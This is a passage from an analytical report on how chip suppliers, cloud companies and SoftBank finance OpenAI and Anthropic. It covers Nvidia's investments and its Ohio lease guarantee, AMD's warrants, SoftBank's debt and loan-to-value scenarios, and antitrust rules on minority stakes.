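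Conditions on future money give an investor strong influence, but only until it pays. For example, Amazon's remaining $35 billion gives OpenAI a reason to list its shares. But OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to list, and its finance chief told staff in August that it would do so in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

Anthropic's listing similarly weakened its investors' leverage. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. As Zinner explains, AMD paid $2.5 billion of this at the listing, so Anthropic no longer had to reach a milestone to get that money. The listing brought Anthropic about $117 billion in total, more than the $70.7 billion it has to pay under its contracts, nearly all for computing, in the year from October 2026. A lab with that much cash can more easily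 refuse an investor's conditions, at least for a year or two.

Influence from supplying computing power lasts longer, because a lab needs it every day and often signs contracts for many years. The investors also help sell the lab's products. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon could hurt Anthropic without casting a vote by giving Claude less prominence in its marketplace.

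It would also hurt itself, since it owns 14.6% of Anthropic and earns money from the computing that Claude uses. Zinner cautions that a supplier's contract rights don't prove that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. The best evidence that suppliers have power over AI developers is still Microsoft's part in Altman's return and the concessions it won in 2025. In both cases, Microsoft had unusual rights to OpenAI's technology in addition to supplying computers.

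SoftBank has less influence of this kind than Microsoft or Amazon. It has no scheduled payments left to withhold, so any real influence it gains over OpenAI will probably come from being the lab's landlord.

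## Do chip suppliers' investments decide who gets compute?

The Ohio campus that SoftBank's SB Energy is building for OpenAI will run almost entirely on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia secured this by agreeing to cover up to $105 billion in losses if OpenAI stops paying rent. The guarantee gives OpenAI a data centre it would have struggled to finance alone, and it keeps competitors' chips out of most of the campus.

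A supplier's money can affect which data centres companies build and whose chips they put in them. It is much harder to tell whether the money also gets a lab scarce chips ahead of other customers, because suppliers don't publish what each customer ordered or when it arrived.

### Nvidia as an investor

Nvidia's equity investments totaled $99 billion in July 2026, according to Nvidia (2026). This included $42.8 billion of marketable shares in listed companies, $47.9 billion of shares in private companies, about $5 billion of listed shares that Nvidia can't sell until the end of 2027, and $3.3 billion in companies that finance infrastructure. A year earlier, the total was about $7 billion, according to *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026).

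Part of the increase came from rising share prices. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July and recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its holdings. One of its best investments was in Intel, a competitor. Those shares cost $5 billion and were worth $30 billion by the end of June.

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on AI companies' stock in nine months, compared with $4.95 billion in the same nine months of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026). It spent about $15.7 billion of that in the quarter to 25 October. Its investment gains that quarter were much smaller, at $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on private companies.

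Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that nearly $50 billion had gone into frontier labs, Dina reports. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It has also put $2 billion each into CoreWeave and Nebius, newer cloud companies that rent out its chips. *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, reports that Nvidia joined 283 funding rounds at 241 companies between 2021 and 2025. Those companies include the smaller model developers Mistral and Cohere.

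Because Nvidia owns shares in so many labs, it has less financial reason to favour one over another. If it delayed Anthropic's chips to help OpenAI, it would reduce the value of its own Anthropic shares. A lab in which Nvidia owns no shares is at greater risk of being disadvantaged, though Nvidia's stakes in other labs are too small to give it much reason to refuse a sale.

### From a $100 billion plan to a $105 billion guarantee

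In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent, which Nvidia described as a partnership to install at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI put each gigawatt into service. In February 2026 Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead.

The smaller deal probably leaves OpenAI freer to buy chips from other suppliers. Under the letter, OpenAI would have received money only as it installed Nvidia's systems, so buying from another supplier could have delayed the next payment. In February, Nvidia invested alongside SoftBank and Amazon, which wanted OpenAI to use Amazon's chips.

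Separately, The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of financing for the Ohio campus. Nvidia's shares fell 5%. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* that by mid-August the proposed guarantee was below $120 billion and at first covered only half of the site. Dina links the cut to investors' worries about how much risk Nvidia was taking. The contracts Nvidia signed later in August capped the guarantee at $105 billion.

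According to Nvidia, SB Energy will build the first 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia's guarantee covers each phase from the start of its lease, and the company expects the first lease to start in the year ending January 2029. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, ask SB Energy to find another tenant, or start a sale of the site. It also covers defined parts of the loss. Nvidia's liability shrinks as OpenAI pays the rent, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

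OpenAI does not have an investment-grade rating, so lenders would charge it a high interest rate if they lent to the project at all. With Nvidia's guarantee, they can rely partly on Nvidia's credit. On $100 billion of debt, each percentage point off the interest rate saves $1 billion a year.

In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, "subject to limited exceptions". Unless the exceptions cover them, OpenAI can't install AMD's accelerators there, or its own. SoftBank can't install the accelerator that it is paying Arm to develop either, even though its own subsidiary is building the campus. (Arm should still earn royalties from the site, because many of Nvidia's systems contain Arm-based processors.)

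The exclusive part of the campus is large. The guarantee covers more than twice the roughly 1.9 gigawatts of computing that OpenAI said it had in 2025. Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts as the site grows. But OpenAI will have other data centres by 2029, and it can put competing chips in those.

Dina reports that another agreement could finance up to $350 billion of chip purchases for the whole project. Nvidia would help arrange the financing but would not guarantee all of it.

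### How money moves in a circle

Suppose a chip supplier invests $10 billion in a lab for 5% of the lab's shares. The lab spends all of the money on the supplier's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make. The supplier's gross margin on the chips is 75%, close to the 74.8% that Nvidia reported in November 2026.

The supplier records $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns shares that it values at $10 billion. But the $10 billion it received is the same money it paid for the shares, so in effect it has swapped chips for shares. Its bank balance has fallen by the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips.

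Whether this is a bargain for the supplier depends on who else wanted the chips.

| | Nobody else would buy the chips | Another customer would pay $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the supplier's cash if it invests | −$2.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| Change in its cash if it doesn't invest | 0 | +$7.5 billion |
| Real cost of the shares | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |

When chips are plentiful, the supplier gets $10 billion of shares for $2.5 billion, so the shares could lose three-quarters of their value before it lost money. This is the case that worries investors, because the supplier has created a sale that would not otherwise have happened. When chips are scarce, the supplier pays full price for its shares and total sales stay the same, but the investment changes who gets the chips.

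Nvidia's situation in 2026 was closer to a shortage. In August it told investors that it was experiencing "certain supply constraints". Its sales were also much larger than its investments. It earned about $294 billion in revenue in the nine months to October, so even if all of the $58.1 billion it invested had come back as chip orders, those orders would have been about 20% of sales. The share would be lower because some of the money went to Nvidia's suppliers.

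The investments may still have supported more sales than this comparison suggests, because a lab or cloud company that has raised money from Nvidia can borrow more from others. According to SOMO, for example, Mistral raised $830 million of debt to buy over 13,000 Nvidia chips. If each dollar from shareholders supported four dollars of borrowing, as in a typical Stargate project, a modest investment could help pay for a much larger order.

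James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, warned that Nvidia is "double exposed". If spending on AI falls, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its stakes in the companies that buy them will lose value. The investor Michael Burry has called the company's approach overreaching.

Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed such concerns. Axios' *Nvidia almighty* reports that he told CNBC in August that the investments would produce "tremendous returns" and that "the risk is low". In Nvidia (2026), he also argues that demand no longer depends on one customer, contrasting the previous year, when "one lab alone was driving the buildout", with a "golden age" of new labs.

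Huang is probably right that Nvidia can afford to lose its investments. If all $99 billion of its holdings became worthless, the loss would be about one and a half times its profit in the quarter to October. Kisner objects that such a loss would come at the worst time, when profits were falling too. Huang's point about new labs is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Nvidia has invested in many of them.

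### Ordinary credit and conditions that tie a customer

Suppliers often help their customers to pay. Aircraft makers finance airlines and carmakers lend to drivers, and a buyer who has repaid the loan is free to choose another make next time. Nvidia's arrangements range from this sort of credit to conditions that limit what a customer can buy:

- Most customers pay shortly after delivery, but Nvidia gives some with investment-grade ratings between 90 days and a year. This is ordinary trade credit. Tunguz calculates that the average time Nvidia waits for payment had risen from 45 days to 60 by July.
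- Nvidia promises some newer cloud companies that it will rent computing they can't sell to anyone else. The clouds buy Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia may receive a share of their revenue from other customers. These promises came to $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October.
- In Ohio, Nvidia backs a customer's rent and in return gets a site that will use almost nothing but its own systems.

Only the Ohio agreement explicitly excludes competing chips. The promises to cloud companies also favour Nvidia, since a cloud company that filled its data centres with AMD's accelerators would not get the same support. But the promises may also widen access to chips, because a start-up in which Nvidia owns no shares can rent from these clouds, and the clouds can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers more.

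Software can tie a customer to a chip supplier more firmly than credit does. Developers write code for Nvidia's chips with a system called CUDA, and that code does not run directly on other companies' chips. France's competition authority identified dependence on CUDA as a possible source of abuse, according to SOMO. A lab that buys its first chips with Nvidia's money may therefore keep buying from Nvidia after that money runs out, although AI systems that write code are making it easier to switch.

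### How AMD, Amazon and Google do it

AMD has used its own shares to win customers. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of accelerators and gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs more AMD chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. At the last target, $600 a share, the whole package would be worth $96 billion.

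The warrants work much like a rebate. The more OpenAI buys from AMD, the more shares it earns, but it can still buy from other suppliers. AMD made a similar deal with Meta in February 2026. Unlike Nvidia's investments, these deals could give the customer part ownership of its supplier. That would be more dangerous for OpenAI's rivals if the shares gave OpenAI control of AMD, but a 10% stake would not give it control.

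AMD's shareholders pay for the rebate, because new shares dilute their own. They may accept this to win a large customer from Nvidia. A small lab can't get such an offer because it doesn't order chips by the gigawatt, so in this case a company's size matters more than who has invested in it.

Amazon invests in Anthropic and also supplies it with chips and cloud services. It put $4 billion into the company in 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud and training partner and agreed to use Trainium, Amazon's accelerator. As of October 2025, Anthropic expected to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Google, another investor, agreed that month to provide Anthropic with up to a million of its TPUs.

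| Arrangement | What the supplier provides | What the lab provides or agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, in stages | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| Nvidia's 2026 purchase of OpenAI shares | $30 billion | About 3.5% of the company |
| Nvidia's Ohio guarantee | Up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults | A site with almost only Nvidia systems |
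| AMD and OpenAI | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion by November 2024 | Shares, Trainium use, Amazon as main cloud |
| Google and Anthropic | Investment and up to a million TPUs | Shares and payments for computing |

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that deals like Amazon's remove a useful check on spending. An ordinary investor wants a lab to spend as little as possible on computing, but an investor that also sells the computing earns more when the lab spends more. The higher costs can then help justify a higher valuation in the next funding round.

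This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Anthropic wasted the money. Two cloud companies compete for Anthropic's orders, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice the $8 billion that Amazon had invested by 2024. Grogan also objects that Amazon relied on its own assumptions to value its Anthropic shares. That objection is much weaker now that Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, because stock market investors set the price.

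### Do other companies wait longer or pay more?

If a supplier favoured the companies it invested in, those companies would get their chips sooner, get more of what they ordered or pay less than similar customers. Testing this properly would require order dates, delivery dates and prices for many buyers, which Nvidia and its competitors keep confidential.

The first deliveries of new chips offer a partial test. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, its latest generation of AI systems, in the quarter to October 2026. According to Blackwood, the first racks were running at CoreWeave, Nebius, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius, which are much smaller than the other three, so the investments may have helped them get the systems early. But Google and Microsoft were also among the first, even though both design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia gave no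 shipment counts, so the list doesn't show how many racks each company received.

In February 2025 CoreWeave, which Nvidia already partly owned, announced that it was the first cloud company to make Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems generally available. Nvidia may have favoured CoreWeave because of its stake, but a simpler explanation is that CoreWeave specialises in installing Nvidia's systems quickly and has no accelerator of its own. Those would be good reasons for Nvidia to supply it first even without owning any of its shares.

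Nvidia's sales figures also don't show how much computing goes to the companies it finances. In the quarter to October, its data-centre revenue from customers other than the hyperscalers was 195% higher than a year earlier, and those customers' share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31% to 44%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This group includes many of the companies that Nvidia finances, but also factories, governments and ordinary businesses. The hyperscalers also rent computing from the newer clouds, so some of the chips sold to those clouds serve Google's or Microsoft's customers.

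It would be more useful to compare labs that Nvidia has funded with labs it hasn't, but few well-funded labs are in the second group. SOMO found that nine of the ten best-funded start-ups on a Forbes list of AI companies have taken money from Nvidia. Nvidia also tends to choose companies that other investors want to fund, so if these companies have more chips than the rest, it may be because they had more money to spend.

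Anthropic is an exception for part of its history. Nvidia agreed to invest in it only in November 2025, and by the end of that year Anthropic was already one of the largest users of AI computing. It had grown that large with money from Amazon and Google but not Nvidia. Meta has built one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips without investment from a chip supplier, paying for them from its advertising business. A new lab with neither a supplier's backing nor a profitable parent would be the most informative case, but few such labs have grown large enough to study.

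There is better evidence that Nvidia offers customers unequal terms. It offers long payment periods only to certain customers with good credit, and guarantees only to partners it selects. Kress told analysts that deciding which customers' data centres to finance takes "a lot of work", Osmonbekov reports. A company that Nvidia turns down can still order chips, but it may have to pay soon after delivery and borrow at a higher rate. For a young lab, these terms could matter as much as how soon it gets its chips.

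Owning shares is not necessary for such favours. Microsoft and Google can get long payment terms because they are rich and place large orders. The steep discounts mentioned in the FTC staff's study also went to large customers.

Governments also cause large differences in access to chips, larger than any investor's decision has caused. In the quarter to July, Nvidia made less than 1% of its data-centre revenue from one of the few accelerators it could still ship to China, because US rules block its best products and Chinese officials discourage purchases of the rest.

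### What regulators are asking Nvidia

Competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea have sent Nvidia broad requests for information. Nvidia says these cover subjects including how it allocates supply, its agreements with customers, and its investments in companies that develop AI models. The authorities can demand the order and delivery records that outsiders lack. They have not publicly accused Nvidia of favouring companies it partly owns, and a request for information is not evidence that it did.

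Earlier complaints were less about Nvidia's investments than about whether it penalised buyers that also used other companies' chips. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that US Justice Department officials were looking into this. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip designer Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that buyers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a competitor. Ross had a reason to make the accusation because Groq competed with Nvidia, and he did not publish any delivery records to support it. Huang told analysts in 2024 that Nvidia tried to "allocate fairly". Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross.

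If customers do fear this, Nvidia can influence what they buy without owning shares in them, as long as they believe it keeps track of their purchases from other suppliers. That belief is strongest during a shortage and should weaken as supply catches up.

The only finding of unequal treatment so far is a preliminary one from China's competition authority, which decided in September 2025 that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker products. Nvidia says that US export controls required it to do so. The case concerns promises Nvidia made when it bought the networking company Mellanox, not its shares in AI labs.

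### Where labs can get compute instead

The largest labs have spread their orders among several suppliers. Besides Nvidia's systems, OpenAI has agreed to use AMD's accelerators and about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and it is adding AMD's. If one supplier delivered late, either lab could shift some of its work to other chips, although engineers would need time to adapt the software.

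Buying from several chip suppliers protects large AI labs from dependence on any one of them, but nearly all of these suppliers are also the labs' investors. Anthropic can use the competition between Amazon and Google as leverage because both want its business. A lab that needs only a few thousand chips has much less bargaining power.

OpenAI has gone further with its own chip, called Jalapeño. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they planned to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators by the end of 2029. OpenAI says Jalapeño beats Nvidia's hardware on some tasks, according to Axios. Even if it is better only on those tasks, OpenAI can move them off Nvidia's chips and negotiate harder over the rest. The Ohio agreement weakens that bargaining position, because OpenAI may not be able to use Jalapeño at its biggest planned site.

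An independent chip design still needs memory and a factory. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Most of this is for memory and manufacturing, which Nvidia is reserving several years ahead. AMD, Google and OpenAI can't use the memory it reserves in competing chips. These orders may limit the alternatives to Nvidia more than its shareholdings do. They also give suppliers a reason to build new factories, but that takes years.

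Renting also gives a lab some independence, because it can move to another cloud when its contract ends without having to sell old hardware. The lab has less independence if the contract lasts for decades, as in Ohio, or if every available cloud runs on Nvidia's systems. Smaller labs may find it easiest to rent from clouds that Nvidia supports, so they can benefit from Nvidia's investments even if they never receive any of its money.

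Companies that want to use AI without training it can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on computers they control. Grogan points out that a developer can't withdraw such a model once a customer has a copy. This gives users some independence from the labs but little from chip makers, because they still need accelerators to run it. Nvidia gains whichever lab's model they choose, and it develops open models itself.

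Nvidia has also announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download most open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's November filing. Axios puts the reported price at $13 billion. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia could make models that run best on its chips more prominent on the site. Developers could still publish the same files elsewhere, so Nvidia would influence which models people find first more than which ones they can get.

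## Does SoftBank's debt weaken its hold?

SoftBank borrowed much of the money it put into OpenAI, and an owner in debt may have to sell shares it would rather keep. At the end of June 2026, SoftBank had ¥18.8 trillion of debt (about $116 billion), up from ¥12.3 trillion a year earlier, according to SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). That figure excludes the debt of Arm and other businesses that finance themselves. The debt could force SoftBank to sell some Arm shares, but probably not enough to lose control of the company.

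### How SoftBank borrows

Lenders judge an investment company partly by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is its net debt (debt minus cash) divided by the value of what it owns. A company with $20 of net debt and $100 of shares has an LTV of 20%. If the shares fall to $50, its LTV rises to 40% even if it borrows nothing more. SoftBank's policy is to keep its LTV below 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency.

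SoftBank has made heavy use of margin loans and bridge loans. A margin loan is secured by shares, and if their price falls below an agreed level, the borrower must add collateral or repay early. SoftBank usually takes out these loans through subsidiaries and borrows 20% to 40% of the shares' initial value. The lenders can claim only the pledged shares. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that lets a buyer pay for something before arranging longer-term finance.

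| Borrowing | Amount | Collateral | If the collateral or reference shares lose value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm margin loan | $20 billion, plus $5 billion added in September 2026 | Arm shares | More collateral or early repayment |
| SoftBank Corp. margin loan | ¥1.2 trillion, about $7 billion | Shares in SoftBank's Japanese phone company | More collateral or early repayment |
| August 2026 loan linked to OpenAI | $10 billion | A cash account | More cash or early repayment |
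| March 2026 bridge loan | Up to $40 billion | None | Already repaid |

Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) describes SoftBank's OpenAI stake as collateral for the August loan, but Singh says SoftBank did not formally pledge the shares. The loan's terms depend on the value of the shares, while the collateral is the borrower's cash account. If Singh is right, a default would not automatically give the lenders any OpenAI shares.

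The bridge loan was due in March 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank drew $30 billion and used $10 billion of it for July's payment to OpenAI. It arranged to repay the last $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early, and then cancelled the facility. It funded the October instalment to OpenAI with foreign-currency bonds it issued in September, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026).

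Press figures for SoftBank's borrowing differ because they cover different loans and dates. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, cites a Bloomberg report of a two-year loan from about 20 banks, separate from the $10 billion loan in August. Bloomberg counted about $37 billion of bonds and loans in 2026 up to mid-September, while 观点新媒体 gives a record $56.5 billion for July to September alone. The larger figure includes money SoftBank raised later in September and probably July's bridge loan. SoftBank used a large part of the $56.5 billion to replace the bridge loan, so its debt rose by much less than that total.

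The debt is expensive. SoftBank Group reported ¥265.8 billion of interest expenses for April to June 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. At that rate, a full year's interest would be roughly $6.5 billion, or nearly 6% of the debt. SoftBank received only about ¥100 billion in interest and dividends that quarter, so it relies on new loans and asset sales to pay its lenders.

### Why SoftBank and S&P get different ratios

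SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio was 13.0% at the end of June, based on ¥10.81 trillion of net debt and ¥83.11 trillion of holdings. Both figures exclude margin loans and similar finance, on the grounds that those lenders can claim only the shares pledged to them. Adding this borrowing back to both figures raises the ratio to about 17.6%.

The credit rating agency S&P, which counts margin loans, put the ratio at 33% at the end of March, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*. SoftBank reported 17% for the same date. Adding back the margin loans would raise that to only about 24%, so S&P must also treat some of SoftBank's other debts or assets more cautiously.

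S&P's method better measures how much SoftBank owes, while SoftBank's measures how much of the debt lenders could recover from its other assets. Even if the law allowed SoftBank to give up its pledged Arm shares, it would find that hard to do because they are part of the stake that gives it control of Arm. It would probably find money elsewhere to keep them.

### What SoftBank has already sold

SoftBank raised $21.3 billion between April and December 2025 by selling shares in Nvidia and two telephone companies, T-Mobile and Deutsche Telekom, according to AlphaSense. Some later coverage makes the Nvidia sale, which took place in October 2025, sound more recent. For example, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) mentions the sale without a date, alongside Nvidia's troubles in November 2026.

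These sales were not enough. Narioka and Brown report in *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet* that SoftBank and its subsidiaries took on another $27 billion of debt in the last three months of 2025. SoftBank borrowed $11.5 billion of this against its Arm shares in December, the month it paid OpenAI $22.5 billion.

IFR, a financial news service, warned in February 2026 that each sale of telephone company shares made SoftBank more dependent on AI. By June, SoftBank's remaining T-Mobile shares were worth only $1.7 billion, and it had already raised about that much against them. Its Intel shares, bought for $2 billion, were more useful because they were worth $12.1 billion and SoftBank could sell them without losing control of anything. But their price also depends on demand for AI, so it could fall at the same time as the value of Arm and OpenAI.

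### What would happen if OpenAI's value fell by 40%

A 40% fall would take OpenAI's valuation from $852 billion to about $511 billion, close to its value in October 2025. SoftBank's stake would then be worth about $66 billion, only slightly more than the $64.6 billion SoftBank paid for it.

The lenders behind the August loan could ask for more cash or for their money back. At the end of June SoftBank had about $14 billion in cash and unused credit. Its policy is to keep enough to repay bonds due over the next two years, which then required about $9 billion. Repaying the whole $10 billion loan from those funds would have left it well short of that $9 billion, so it would have needed to sell something, issue more bonds or borrow more against Arm.

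Arm's shares would probably fall as well, because hopes for AI support both companies' values. To see the effect on SoftBank's LTV, suppose it owns:

- Arm shares worth $250 billion, with a $25 billion margin loan against them
- OpenAI shares worth $110 billion
- other holdings worth $115 billion, after subtracting any loans against them

It also has $85 billion of other net debt, including the loan linked to OpenAI. These round numbers are close to SoftBank's position at August share prices, with its later payments to OpenAI and the larger Arm loan added. By SoftBank's method, its LTV is

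85 / (250 − 25 + 110 + 115) = 85 / 450 = 18.9%

The table shows the LTV after a 40% fall, before SoftBank sells anything or repays any debt.

| What falls by 40% | LTV by SoftBank's method | LTV with the Arm loan counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| OpenAI | 20.9% | 25.5% |
| Arm | 24.3% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI and Arm | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| All holdings | 32.7% | 38.6% |

A fall in OpenAI's value alone would leave SoftBank within its normal 25% limit, as SoftBank calculates it. Arm is the bigger danger because SoftBank's stake in it is worth more than twice its stake in OpenAI. Arm's shares fell from $354.57 at the end of June to $274.58 on 5 August, which cut the value of SoftBank's stake by about $74 billion, more than SoftBank has paid for all its OpenAI shares.

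If all its holdings fell by 40%, SoftBank could return to 25% by selling $26.7 billion of them and repaying debt. If it sold only Arm shares, at the lower price, its stake would fall from 86% to about 71%. It could still elect Arm's directors, but it might need other shareholders' support to change Arm's constitution. SoftBank would have to sell about $63 billion of Arm shares to lose its majority, far more than the $26.7 billion it would need to sell.

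The sale could be harder than this suggests. Other investors own only about 14% of Arm, so SoftBank would be trying to sell more shares than they hold together. A sale that large would probably push the price down further, which could require SoftBank to provide more collateral for its Arm loan.

### The losses of November 2026

On 10 November SoftBank reported a loss of ¥1.12 trillion, or about $7 billion, for July to September. Analysts had expected a small profit, according to 观点新媒体, and SoftBank had earned ¥2.5 trillion in the same quarter of 2025. One cause was a $3.73 billion write-down on an American data-centre project. SoftBank leaves changes in Arm's share price out of its profit, so the fall in Arm's shares that 观点新媒体 also mentions can't have caused the loss directly. SoftBank does count those changes in its loan-to-value ratio (LTV).

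OpenAI did not cause the loss either, because SoftBank valued its stake at the price from February's funding round, and that price had not changed. However, *Softbank-Aktie* (2026), a German market report from December, states that OpenAI's revenue was about 20% behind its plan and that growth had practically stopped since the end of the third quarter. If investors pay less for OpenAI in its next round, SoftBank may have to record the whole fall in its stake's value at once.

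On 20 November SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.58% during a wider technology sell-off, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026). Another outlet reported 14.4%, probably because it took the price at a different time. The fall doesn't trigger the terms of the Arm loan, which depend on Arm's share price, but it makes it more expensive for SoftBank to raise money by selling new shares.

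Before this, in July, S&P had raised its outlook for SoftBank from negative to stable because the rise in Arm's share price had reduced SoftBank's LTV. It kept the rating at BB+, one step below investment grade. The Japanese agency JCR rated SoftBank higher, at A, but had a negative outlook in August. S&P's reason for raising its outlook is weaker now that Arm's shares have fallen from their June level.

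OpenAI's stock market listing, planned for 2027 or sooner, would make it easier for SoftBank to sell its OpenAI shares or borrow against them. But while a private company's valuation may stay the same for months, a listed price changes every day, so a loan tied to it could require SoftBank to put up more cash after a week of falling prices.

### SoftBank's reply

SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, answers these worries in SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, published in July 2026. He argues that when SoftBank has to pay for an investment, it is rarely the best time to sell a holding. He says a bridge loan lets the company act quickly and arrange cheaper or longer-term financing later. He prefers borrowing against shares to selling them, because a seller gives up any future gains.

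Goto accepts that SoftBank can't control what its holdings are worth, but says it can control its LTV by limiting its debt. If the ratio worsened, SoftBank could sell assets, borrow against them, or issue hybrid bonds, which count partly as shareholders' money. For power plants and data centres, SoftBank plans to use loans that lenders can recover only from the project. He also notes that Alibaba and Arm earned SoftBank far more than the cost of its debt.

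SoftBank's record supports part of this. Its LTV, as the company calculates it, has not exceeded 21.6% at the end of any quarter since mid-2021, and it repaid the bridge loan early. But these remedies would work less well in a crash, when SoftBank would be selling at low prices and lenders would be less willing to accept its shares as collateral. Large profits on Alibaba also don't make OpenAI a safe investment. S&P's Makiko Yoshimura described OpenAI as "a startup with significant AI innovation risk and lots of competition".

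### What the debt means for control

Banks that lend to SoftBank don't get a vote at Arm or OpenAI, but they decide whether to renew its loans and on what terms, which could limit what SoftBank buys next. Semafor notes that many of the banks behind the August loan had also helped finance the OpenAI stake, so a small group of lenders could have considerable influence if they all became cautious at once. They would probably press SoftBank to sell assets or stop investing, since they mainly want to be repaid.

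An owner can gradually lose a holding this way, as SoftBank did with Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. SoftBank once owned about a third of Alibaba. It raised money through contracts that let it settle by handing over Alibaba shares, and by 2023 it had given up almost its entire stake. It made a large profit but lost its influence over the company.

If SoftBank sold Arm shares on the stock market, ownership would spread among many investors. SoftBank could also sell a large block to one buyer, such as a technology company or a government's investment fund. If that buyer wanted control, Arm would have a different dominant owner, and competition authorities might object as they did when Nvidia tried to buy Arm. OpenAI shares would give a buyer much less power, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint every director.

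Debt also makes it harder for SoftBank to oppose OpenAI. Its OpenAI shares make up roughly a quarter of its holdings in the example, and it is building data centres that OpenAI will rent. A public quarrel could reduce the value of the shares and make lenders less confident that OpenAI will pay its rent. An investor with less debt could wait for the dispute to pass, but SoftBank might need to refinance a loan during it.

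In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the industry to slow the development of more capable AI. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the next trading day, Stanciuc reports. SoftBank has a strong financial reason to oppose a slowdown, because it needs its AI investments to grow fast enough to support its debt, but it has little power to make OpenAI go faster.

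## Which rules and remedies could limit concentrated control?

SoftBank's lenders may push it to sell shares to get their money back, but the buyer could be a worse owner for Arm's customers. Competition authorities can force a sale to protect those customers. However, most merger law applies to investors who gain control of a company, and SoftBank's 13% of OpenAI doesn't give it control. American law also covers small stakes, but the government would have to show that the stake was likely to harm competition.

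### When merger law reaches a 13% stake

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, an American law of 1914, forbids buying any part of a company's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The best-known case about a minority stake concerned the chemical company DuPont, which owned 23% of General Motors and supplied it with paint and fabrics for cars. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake broke the law because it gave DuPont an advantage over other suppliers, and DuPont eventually had to sell the shares. It had bought them about 40 years earlier, so a stake can be ruled illegal decades after the purchase, even if nobody objected at the time.

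Section 7 exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the owner doesn't use them to reduce competition. SoftBank would struggle to claim this exemption, since Son calls OpenAI part of his strategy and SoftBank is building data centres for it. A lawsuit would still be hard to win. SoftBank owns 86% of Arm but only 13% of OpenAI, so it would usually lose more than it gained by turning away Arm's customers to help OpenAI.

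Investors must also notify the FTC and the Justice Department before buying voting shares worth more than a set threshold, which is $133.9 million in 2026. Purely passive investors are exempt if they end up with 10% or less, so a 13% holder doesn't qualify. But the rules count shares as voting only if they help elect directors, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. SoftBank may therefore never have had to report its OpenAI shares. The same could be true of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, which carry no general vote. Limiting investors' voting rights to protect a lab from their control can therefore also remove their duty to notify regulators.

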